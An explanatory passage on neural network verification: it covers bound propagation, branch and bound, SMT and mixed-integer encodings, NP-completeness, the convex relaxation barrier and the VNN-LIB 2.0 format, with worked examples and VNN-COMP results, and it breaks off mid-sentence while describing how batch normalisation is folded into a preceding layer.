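# Limits of single neural network verifiers and how combining tools extends them

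## What does a neural network verifier prove, and how does it work?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each class, and a flight controller takes sensor readings and returns a score for each manoeuvre. Engineers choose the function's general structure, and training on examples sets its thousands or millions of constants. Engineers usually check the network by running it on examples held back from training, which shows how it behaves on those examples but doesn't guarantee how it behaves on other inputs.

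A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition, or to find an input that doesn't.

The field's oldest benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers experimented with replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that simulation is not enough for a network, because a faulty advisory may lie between the simulated points. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" over a defined range of situations with an intruder directly ahead.

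Verifiers try to prove narrow statements about what a network should or should not do. They cannot prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define mathematically what that means, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*.

### The verification problem and its answers

Write N for the network, P for the condition on inputs and Q for the condition on outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the verification problem as deciding whether

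for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x)).

A counterexample is an x for which P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) fails. One counterexample refutes the property, but a proof has to cover every x that satisfies P, and there are usually infinitely many.

Researchers most often study local robustness, the property that every input within a given distance of a chosen input gets the same class. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which, for an image a with label c, P(x) requires that each pixel of x differ from the same pixel of a by no more than a small number ε, and Q requires that class c score higher than every other class. A proof covers every image in that small box around a, but it doesn't show how the network classifies a second photograph of the same object.

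A network small enough to verify by hand will serve for the rest of this section. Its building block is the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The input condition is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the property to verify is y ≤ 1.5. A person soon sees that y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 here, so the property is true. A verifier must prove this mechanically from the weights alone.

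A verifier's run can end in one of four ways. It may prove the property, find a counterexample, return "unknown" because its method finished without deciding, or hit the time limit. In 2026, the field's annual competition awarded 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout, and it deducted 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Counterexamples are easy to check, since anyone can run the network on them, so when two tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation.

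A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete one settles every problem of the kind it supports, given enough time and memory. SobolBox, a 2026 competitor, is not sound. It samples inputs and then searches for the largest and smallest outputs near the promising ones. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, but its developer labels such answers "high-confidence but unsound" because the search may have missed a worse input. Completeness takes more computation than soundness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", so PyRAT may not finish in the time a user has.

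Soundness is also limited in practice, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is right to refer to methods as "claimed to be both sound and complete". Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound but acknowledged that their implementation, which uses rounded arithmetic for speed, does not guarantee soundness.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

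*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) compared thirteen verifiers and found little overlap in the file formats they could read. Some tools had their properties written into the source code. The field has since settled on two formats. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores the network as a graph of operations and their constants, and common training frameworks can export networks to this format. VNN-LIB stores the property as a list of assertions about the network's inputs and outputs.

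A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, so its author has to negate the output condition first. In the notation of version 2.0, the assertions for the worked example are:

```
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

If some x satisfies all three lines, the verifier answers "sat" (satisfiable) and the property is false. If none does, it answers "unsat" and the property holds. This confuses newcomers, but the verifier is searching for a violation, so "sat" means that one exists. For local robustness, the negated condition is that at least one other class scores as high as c. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this one-line formula grows to a couple of thousand lines when written out for an image network with 792 inputs and ten classes.

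*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version of VNN-LIB in December 2025. It adds queries about several networks at once, access to hidden layers and explicit number types. By the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 file. Its designers, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that they also had to deal with ONNX's lack of a formal definition of what its operations compute. They introduced a type called "real", which lets whoever writes a query explicitly allow a verifier to ignore rounding. Even with a shared format, some tools cannot handle some files, because each verifier supports only some of ONNX's operations.

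### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. The cheapest form uses intervals. On the worked example it runs as follows:

1. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
2. ReLU maps [−1, 1] to [0, 1], so both hidden neurons lie in [0, 1].
3. Their sum y lies in [0, 2].

The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, so the verdict is "unknown". The bound is loose because interval arithmetic adds the two neurons' upper bounds as if the neurons were independent. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

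Linear bounds keep the connection to x. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from l, below zero, to u, above zero. The straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph lies on or above the graph everywhere in between, which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper bound for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2 and the upper bound for ReLU(−x) is (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and leaves 1, so y ≤ 1 over the whole region. This proves the property in a single pass.

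These lines form a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every true behaviour of the network and perhaps some false ones. At x = 0, for instance, they allow each neuron to reach 1/2 and y to reach 1, though the real output is 0. This false point doesn't change the answer here, but in a deeper network the slack passes to the next layer, where it can grow.

The verifier can choose among many lines below the graph, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every slope α between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that y ≥ −0.1. With slope α₁ for ReLU(x) and α₂ for ReLU(−x), the bound is y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x, and its right side can be as low as −|α₁ − α₂| over the region. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which proves the claim, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. A method called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is related to the procedure that trains networks.

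SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition as a baseline, came ninth of thirteen tools. It first runs a gradient-based search for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds with CROWN, then tries α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if the bounds still do not suffice. The search is needed because bounds of this type can never refute a property. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, the bounds would again give y ≤ 1, which does not settle the question, but running the network once at x = 1 would show that the property is false.

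### Branch and bound

A ReLU complicates verification only when its input can be either positive or negative. If the bounds show that the input is never negative, the ReLU returns it unchanged, and if the input is never positive, the ReLU returns zero. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and a verifier can replace it with an exact linear expression. In the worked example, neither neuron is stable over [−1, 1].

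Branch and bound creates stable neurons by splitting the problem into cases. Bunel and colleagues first put the property into a standard form, in which an extra final layer computes a margin. Here the margin is m = 1.5 − y, and the property holds if m never falls below zero. The procedure then goes like this:

1. Start a list of open cases that contains only the full region.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on m. If the bound is zero or more, close the case.
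3. Otherwise run the network on some inputs from the case. If one of them gives a negative m, report it as a counterexample and stop.
4. If none does, split the case in two and put both parts on the list.
5. When the list is empty, report the property as proved.

Interval bounds over the full region give m ≥ −0.5, which is inconclusive because it allows a negative m, although no input produces one. The procedure then splits the region at x = 0 and applies interval bounds to each half. For x in [0, 1], both neurons are stable, with ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x ≤ 1. For x in [−1, 0], the roles are reversed and y = −x ≤ 1. Both halves therefore give m ≥ 0.5, which proves the property for the full region.

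In this tiny network, halving the input range gives the same split as fixing the sign of a neuron's input, but in general the two differ. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the input range works very well for networks with few inputs but often fails on larger ones, where verifiers do better by picking an unstable neuron and considering "input at most zero" and "input at least zero" separately. One good split of either kind can fix many neurons. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others. Relusplitter, a tool behind one of the 2026 benchmarks, uses this effect in reverse by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable. The network still computes the same function, but the property becomes harder to verify.

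For ReLU networks this procedure can be complete. Once every neuron in a case is stable, the network is linear there, and linear programming (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) gives an exact answer. The number of cases is finite, though it can be enormous. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses this approach. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and includes the sign condition from each split when computing them. It would not need to split the worked example, because linear bounds already give y ≤ 1 on the full region.

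### Constraint solving

Another approach writes the search for a counterexample as a system of equations and inequalities and passes it to a solver. For the worked example the unknowns are x, y and the two hidden values a and b:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b, y > 1.5.

Everything except the two ReLU equations is linear, and solvers have handled linear systems efficiently for decades. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, adds logical case analysis to this arithmetic. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' SMT procedure, lets the solver temporarily violate the ReLU equations. It could start with x = 0, a = 0.8, b = 0.8 and y = 1.6, which satisfies all the linear constraints. But ReLU(0) is 0, so a and b should both be 0. Correcting a lowers y to 0.8, below the required 1.5, and further repairs run into similar conflicts. After a set number of attempts on the same neuron (five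 in their implementation), the procedure splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0, where y = x, and x ≤ 0, where y = −x. In both cases y cannot exceed 1.5, which contradicts the constraints, so the answer is "unsat" and the property holds.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is a widely used tool of this type. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool first propagates bounds through the constraints, so that it can replace stable ReLUs with linear constraints. It then looks for an assignment by minimising the total violation of the remaining ReLU equations, and splits where that seems most useful. It also computes CROWN-type linear bounds at every new stage of the search. On the worked example, those bounds would contradict y > 1.5 before the first split. Marabou can also write a certificate for an "unsat" answer, which a separate program can check.

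Mixed-integer programming encodes the case distinction as a number. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. For a = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ δ, a ≤ x + 1 − δ.

Setting δ = 0 forces a to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces a to equal x. The solver then maximizes y. Solvers of this type usually start with an easier problem in which δ can take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the last two constraints gives 2a ≤ x + 1, which is the upper line from bound propagation. The easier problem therefore has a maximum of 1, and the solver can stop without setting any switch to 0 or 1.

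### Layer-by-layer reachable sets

A verifier can also follow the whole input region through the network as a geometric object. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, does this with star sets, which describe a region by a centre, some directions and linear constraints on how far the region extends in each direction.

In the worked example, the input set is the interval [−1, 1]. The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which turns the interval into a line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). ReLU bends that segment at the origin, so an exact analysis cuts it into two pieces, one from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Adding the coordinates maps each piece to the interval [0, 1]. The last step checks whether this output set overlaps the forbidden region y > 1.5, and it does not.

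An exact analysis can return every counterexample as well as a verdict. If the question were whether y ≤ 0.9, it could return all x beyond 0.9 in either direction. However, each unstable neuron may cut every existing piece in two. NNV can avoid this by enclosing the bent shape in one larger set, but the result may then be inconclusive. In the 2026 competition, NNV first sampled inputs for counterexamples, then tried a coarse enclosure, then a finer one, and finally exact analysis where possible.

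### Precision and cost on the same problem

All of these methods faced the same two neurons, yet they did different amounts of work and did not all reach an answer.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Cases in the final argument | Verdict on y ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 | 1 | unknown |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 1 | proved |
| Branch and bound with interval bounds | 1 in each case | 2 | proved |
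| Reluplex-style SMT solving | none; derives a contradiction | 2 | proved |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1 | 1, with the switches left open | proved |
| Exact reachable set | 1, with the full range [0, 1] | 2 | proved |

An interval pass takes little more computation than running the network. Linear bounds take more, because the verifier has to trace each expression back through the earlier layers, but here they save a split. In a large network, checking a few cases with tight bounds may be faster or slower than checking very many cases with loose ones. The families also overlap more than the table suggests. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex is itself a form of branch and bound, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends the point to today's SMT-based and graphics-processor tools. In practice, the families differ in how they compute bounds and how they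 choose the next split.

An early experiment by Katz and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They gave each solver four hours per query on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. All eight queries had a solution. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three of them in about a second each, while Reluplex took two to eight seconds. Gurobi timed out on the other five, which Reluplex solved in 4 to 93 seconds each. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise.

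## Why do verifiers run out of time or memory on larger networks?

Splitting a problem into cases is costly because the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Such a neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Two unstable neurons allow four on/off patterns, three allow eight, and n allow 2ⁿ. The network is linear within each pattern, so a verifier could in principle solve the patterns one by one. At 10,000 patterns a second, that would take:

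| Unstable neurons | Patterns | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 30 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 years |
| 50 | 1.13 quadrillion | over 3,500 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more neurons in the same time, because each neuron can double the number of on/off patterns to check. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns if all of them were unstable. Many patterns can never occur (ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never both on, for example), but a verifier has to prove that they can't. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also appears in practice, limiting solvers that simply enumerate the cases to very small networks.

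### Verification is NP-complete

Probably no algorithm avoids this growth on every problem. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. It is also NP-complete if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them, and nobody has found one after decades of trying.

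The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which was already known to be NP-complete, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. Take this formula:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c).

The translation goes as follows:

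1. Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. Each clause becomes one ReLU. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the clause's three terms, its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1.
3. The network adds up the clause outputs. The formula has a solution if some input makes the sum equal the number of clauses.

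Here the two clauses give 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) and 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1). With a = 1 and b = c = 0, both equal 1 and the sum is 2, so these values satisfy the formula. With a = b = 0 and c = 1, the first clause gives 0 and the sum is only 1. A verifier that can decide whether the sum ever reaches 2 can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

The network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so they must still be restricted to exactly 0 or 1 to represent the variables of a formula. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add two ReLUs to compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a small number. Their appendix requires the result to lie between 0 and ε, but this allows every input between 0 and 1, including x = 0.5, which gives 0. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes this, because that happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

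Their argument that verification is in NP also had a gap. Running the network on a counterexample is a quick check only if the counterexample doesn't have too many digits, and their argument gave no limit on the number of digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of an earlier paper, supplies one.

Verification is NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved this for simple properties and networks with just one layer, and also for networks that meet only minimal requirements on their parameters.

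NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many verification problems are much easier. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a benchmark of 100 networks from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the seven verifiers in the 2025 competition solved all of them. The original ACAS Xu verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

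### How bounds discard cases, and when they fail

Verifiers can solve such problems because bounds let them discard most patterns without examining them. Suppose a network has 30 unstable neurons, and the bounds prove the property for a case in which the verifier has fixed ten of them. That one proof covers all 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of the other twenty. If no case needs more than ten splits, the verifier examines at most 2,047 cases, which takes a fifth of a second at the rate above instead of 30 hours.

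Bounds fail to close a case when their error exceeds the property's margin, which is the distance between the worst true output and the permitted limit. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with no margin at all. Their network computes the larger of two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

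The property to verify, that the output never exceeds 1, is true, but linear bounds prove only that the output never exceeds 1.5. Suppose the verifier halves the range of x and keeps halving the part next to x = 1. After n halvings, the bound for that part is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1.33 after one halving and 1.001 after ten. The bound never reaches 1, so that part always remains unproven, and splitting the range of y as well doesn't help.

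A single split on the sign of y − x solves the problem. If y is at least x, the output is x + (y − x) = y, and otherwise it is x. Neither exceeds 1. With a looser limit of 1.01, repeatedly halving the range of x would also work, but it would take several dozen splits.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

Larger networks usually have more layers, and the error in the bounds can grow from layer to layer. A small network that Katz and colleagues use as an example shows how:

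y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The second term is zero when x is positive and the first is zero when x is negative, so y = x in both cases. Feeding the output into another copy of the network therefore changes nothing, and inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs between −1 and 1 however many copies we stack.

Linear bounds do not preserve this. The upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2. Some methods, such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ, give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, so that ReLU(−x) ≥ −x/2. Subtracting this lower bound from the upper line gives y ≤ x + 1/2, which can be as large as 1.5. The second copy therefore starts from the wider range [−1.5, 1.5], which puts its lines further apart and raises its bound to 2.25. Every further copy multiplies the bound by 1.5.

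CROWN can choose the lower slope freely. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which never exceeds 1, so the range stops growing. But this choice weakens the link between output and input. Suppose we want to prove that the output exceeds the input by at most 0.4. The true difference is always 0, but even the best choice of lines gives a bound of 0.5 for a single copy, and the bound gets looser with depth.

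| Copies | Bound on y with equal slopes (true maximum 1) | Best bound on y − x with each neuron relaxed separately (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 1.85 |

With ten copies, the best bound on y − x is hardly better than 2, the bound we get from the ranges of x and y alone.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The last column of the table uses the triangle relaxation, which combines the upper line of each ReLU with both lower limits, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. The resulting triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph over the given range. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much verifiers would gain from using this relaxation at every neuron and solving the resulting optimisation problem exactly.

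"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" proves that the optimal layer-by-layer convex relaxation limits a large family of methods, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ and CROWN. Computing this optimum for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs took more than 22 CPU-years. The experiments measured the largest pixel change up to which each image's classification could be proved robust. The optimum was only slightly larger than the result of an existing fast method, while attacks found counterexamples only at distances 1.5 to 5 times larger.

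Part of that gap may come from the attacks, which can miss a nearby counterexample. But Salman and colleagues also compared the share of images each method left unproved with exact results from mixed-integer programming, and there too the optimal relaxation closed little of the gap. Faster or more careful versions of the same kind of relaxation would therefore gain little.

The stacked network shows what goes wrong. At x = 0, the relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be 1/2 and ReLU(−x) to be 0. Each value is permissible for its own neuron, but the two never occur together, because the true values always satisfy

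ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

A relaxation that covers both neurons jointly can include this equation, and then it proves that y − x = 0 for any number of copies. But a joint relaxation of k neurons may have to cover 2ᵏ patterns. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem.

That paper gets past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation uses only the weighted sum that enters a neuron, while the paper's relaxation also uses the individual inputs. For example, if a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. This allows a = 1/2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the true value is 0. Since x₁ is at most 1, a cannot exceed x₂, and adding a ≤ x₂ removes the false point. In the paper's experiments,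 a fast algorithm based on such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible algorithm that stays within the barrier.

### The time and memory that bounds require

Tight bounds take a lot of computation. The triangle relaxation needs a range for every hidden neuron, and finding the tightest range it can provide means solving separate optimisation problems for each neuron. Salman and colleagues note that a practical network can require millions of these problems.

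Memory runs short for a similar reason. VGG-16, an image classifier in the competition, takes 150,528 input values. A linear bound on one neuron in terms of all these inputs has 150,528 coefficients, which occupy about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing an upper and a lower bound for each of a million neurons would take 1.2 terabytes. The largest graphics card available in the 2026 competition had 24 gigabytes of memory.

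To save memory, verifiers work in batches or exploit the many zeros in their tables of coefficients. Ladner and colleagues report that, for 2026, the developers of the verifier nnenum reduced its memory use on convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. Branch and bound needs additional memory because each open case can have its own set of bounds. On deep residual networks, whose layers also receive values from layers further back, a verifier can run out of graphics card memory before it reaches its time limit.

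### Better splits and cuts

Recent work tries to close more cases with each split. Hjort and Rezine based their tool DCut on the observation from their max(x, y) example. Older input-splitting tools halve the range of one input at a time. DCut picks an unstable neuron and cuts the input region where a linear bound on that neuron's input crosses zero, which may be along a diagonal. The neuron is then stable on either side of the cut, though a strip where its sign is undecided may remain between them.

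DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an input-splitting tool from 2018, on 93.53% of the ACAS Xu problems. It proved one property with 64 subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.58% of the problems, because every cut requires linear programming. The experiment isolates the effect of diagonal cuts well, but it doesn't show an advantage over current verifiers.

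Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added to its verifier in 2025, shrinks cases before splitting them further. Suppose an input x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and the bounds show that the margin is at least x₁ − 0.25. Any counterexample must have x₁ below 0.25, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the region. The smaller region also gives tighter bounds on the hidden neurons.

The team reported that this more than halved both problem size and running time on properties about the stability of neural network controllers. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, which collects results on a benchmark of this kind, shows a smaller reduction in time. The most thorough version of clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142.3 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds.

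On networks for databases and video streaming, the same version made verification slower. In Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, the number of subproblems fell from 4.4 million to 2.1 million, but the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A lighter version took 1,166 seconds. On both benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved the same number of properties with clipping as without it, so the only gain was speed.

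Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that exclude false points from a relaxation without excluding any true ones that could still matter. α,β-CROWN uses a method called BICCOS, which derives such constraints from the search itself. If the verifier has closed the case "neuron 3 on, neuron 7 on, neuron 12 off", no counterexample can have that combination. With the switches δ from mixed-integer programming, this becomes

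δ₃ + δ₇ + (1 − δ₁₂) ≤ 2.

The verifier never returns to that case, so this constraint alone saves little. But if the verifier can show that neuron 12 was irrelevant, the shorter constraint δ₃ + δ₇ ≤ 1 also tightens the bounds in other branches. Because the constraint links several neurons, it lets the verifier get past the convex relaxation barrier without relaxing all of them jointly.

### Network size and difficulty

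A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The same verifier settled only 125 of 200 problems about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

Some problems in the VGG-16 benchmark change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel changes, most of the neurons may be stable, however many parameters the network has. In the transformer benchmark, all 3,072 inputs vary by up to 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions.

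The selection of problems widens the contrast. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, removed every image that a simple bound could prove robust or for which an attack found a counterexample. Time limits also differed in the 2026 edition, averaging 20 minutes for a VGG-16 problem and 100 seconds for a transformer problem.

Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Salman and colleagues describe earlier work in which exact verification was fast for networks trained to have tight linear bounds and much slower for normally trained ones. A larger input region also makes the same network harder to verify, because more neurons can change sign within that region.

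VGG-16 was still the largest network in the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues. The next largest were an image generator with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and a set of lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Benchmarks that vary every pixel and leave out the easy images use much smaller networks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 175 of 200 such problems for an image classifier with 3.6 million parameters, and 129 of 200 for two others with 2.5 and 3.8 million.

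## Which networks and properties do verifiers reject, and how can these be rewritten?

A verifier needs a rule for every operation in a network. For a ReLU, the rule may be a pair of bounding lines or a split on the sign of the neuron's input. A verifier that lacks a rule for an operation can't analyze any network that contains it, however small. A verifier can also lack support for a property. For example, a tool built for local robustness can't accept the property that a predicted price rises with floor area.

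To add an operation to a verifier based on bound propagation, developers must write a bounding rule for it and prove that the rule is correct, as Shriver and colleagues point out. The alternative is to rewrite the problem using only operations the verifier already handles.

### Layers and activation functions

Fully connected and convolutional layers compute weighted sums, which are easy to bound. The gaps in verifiers' support are mostly in the operations between these layers. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent that came seventh in the 2026 competition, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, according to Ladner and colleagues. It entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. By contrast, α,β-CROWN has rules for sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and pooling, and it accepts recurrent networks and transformers. PyRAT supports softmax and the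 floor function, which rounds a number down to an integer.

Verifiers support ReLU networks best, partly because splitting can divide these networks into cases that are exactly linear. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), stays curved however many times its input range is split. Splitting tightens the bounds on a sigmoid network but can't reduce it to a finite set of linear cases.

Some verifiers also don't support networks with branches. Neurify, a verifier from 2018, expects a series of convolutional layers followed by a series of fully connected ones, all with ReLUs. A residual network doesn't fit this pattern because its skip connections carry values past one or more layers and add them back later. The verifier nnenum gained some support for residual connections only in 2026.

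Other gaps are much smaller but can still stop a tool. Agate, an early-stage verifier that David Shriver entered in 2026, could not process operations whose output shape depends on the input. Its property parser also lacked strict inequalities, so it would have failed on `(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))`. SobolBox runs the network without examining its internals, so it can handle unusual layers, but its sampling method supports at most 21,201 inputs, too few for VGG-16, which has 150,528.

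These gaps used to be wider. ONNX defines well over a hundred operations, and in 2021 Shriver and colleagues counted how many of them several tools could read. ERAN, a toolkit that includes the verifier DeepPoly, read 22, nnenum read 15, and Marabou and VeriNet read 12 each.

### Forms of property

Early verifiers were even more restrictive about properties. Reluplex had no property format, so its developers wrote a custom version of the program for each ACAS Xu property. MIPVerify, a mixed-integer tool, accepted only local robustness. Such choices also made benchmarks hard to reuse. Neurify's developers built one from DAVE, a 10,276-neuron steering network for self-driving cars, but wrote its properties into the verifier's source code. Shriver and colleagues report that, because of its format, no other verifier had used this "potentially great benchmark".

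Many tools also require the input region to be a box, in which each input varies independently within its own range. Fifty of the 200 DAVE properties concern brightness. Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, so the possible changes to a two-pixel image lie on a diagonal line. The smallest box around that line also contains images in which only one pixel gets brighter. A proof for the box would cover the line, but a counterexample in the box might be an image that brightening can't produce.

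Until recently, the standard format, VNN-LIB 1.0, assumed one network with one input array and one output array, and it had no precise grammar. According to Roy and colleagues, developers responded by implementing incompatible variants. A file that one tool could read might fail in another, even if both supported the network and the property.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 2.0 came out in December 2025, after Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia asked for comments on a draft that July on vnn-list, the field's mailing list. The new version has a formal grammar and defines precisely what each query means. A query can refer to hidden layers, several networks, or several copies of one network. Networks can also have several inputs and outputs, such as an image and a list of numbers about it.

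Monotonicity, the property that a larger input never gives a smaller output, needs two copies of a network. A counterexample consists of two inputs, x and u, with x ≤ u but f(x) > f(u). Leaving out the version number and the ranges of the inputs, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
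  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

Under version 1.0, users had to build a single network that did the same job. One way is to replace u by x + d, where d ranges from 0 to some limit. A new first layer computes x and x + d, two copies of f run side by side, and a new last layer subtracts the second result from the first. The property is then that f(x) − f(x + d) never exceeds 0.

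Roy and colleagues object that this workaround loses the information that the two halves are the same network, so the verifier can't reuse bounds from one half in the other. They also object that the verified file is not the one that will run in practice. The line `(equal-to f)` avoids both problems. A similar declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

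The new language supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a property that involves a sine, a square root or division by a variable cannot be translated directly. Tools also do not have to support the whole language. For example, a verifier can declare through a standard command that it accepts only queries about a single network.

Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick but uneven. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most version 2.0 files in the 2026 competition and fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they didn't recognize. Four benchmarks in the competition's second, "extended" track had no version 1.0 files. They made up 200 of that track's 245 problems, and only six of the thirteen tools scored any points there.

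### Rewriting layers

Exact rewriting changes a network's structure but not its output, so a proof about the rewritten network applies to the original. Batch normalisation is the standard example. During training, this operation keeps the values in a network at a convenient scale. Once training is over, it applies fixed constants to each value z from the layer before:

γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are a mean and a variance estimated during training, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the preceding layer computes z = Wx + b, substituting this for z gives another layer of the same kind, W′x + b′, with

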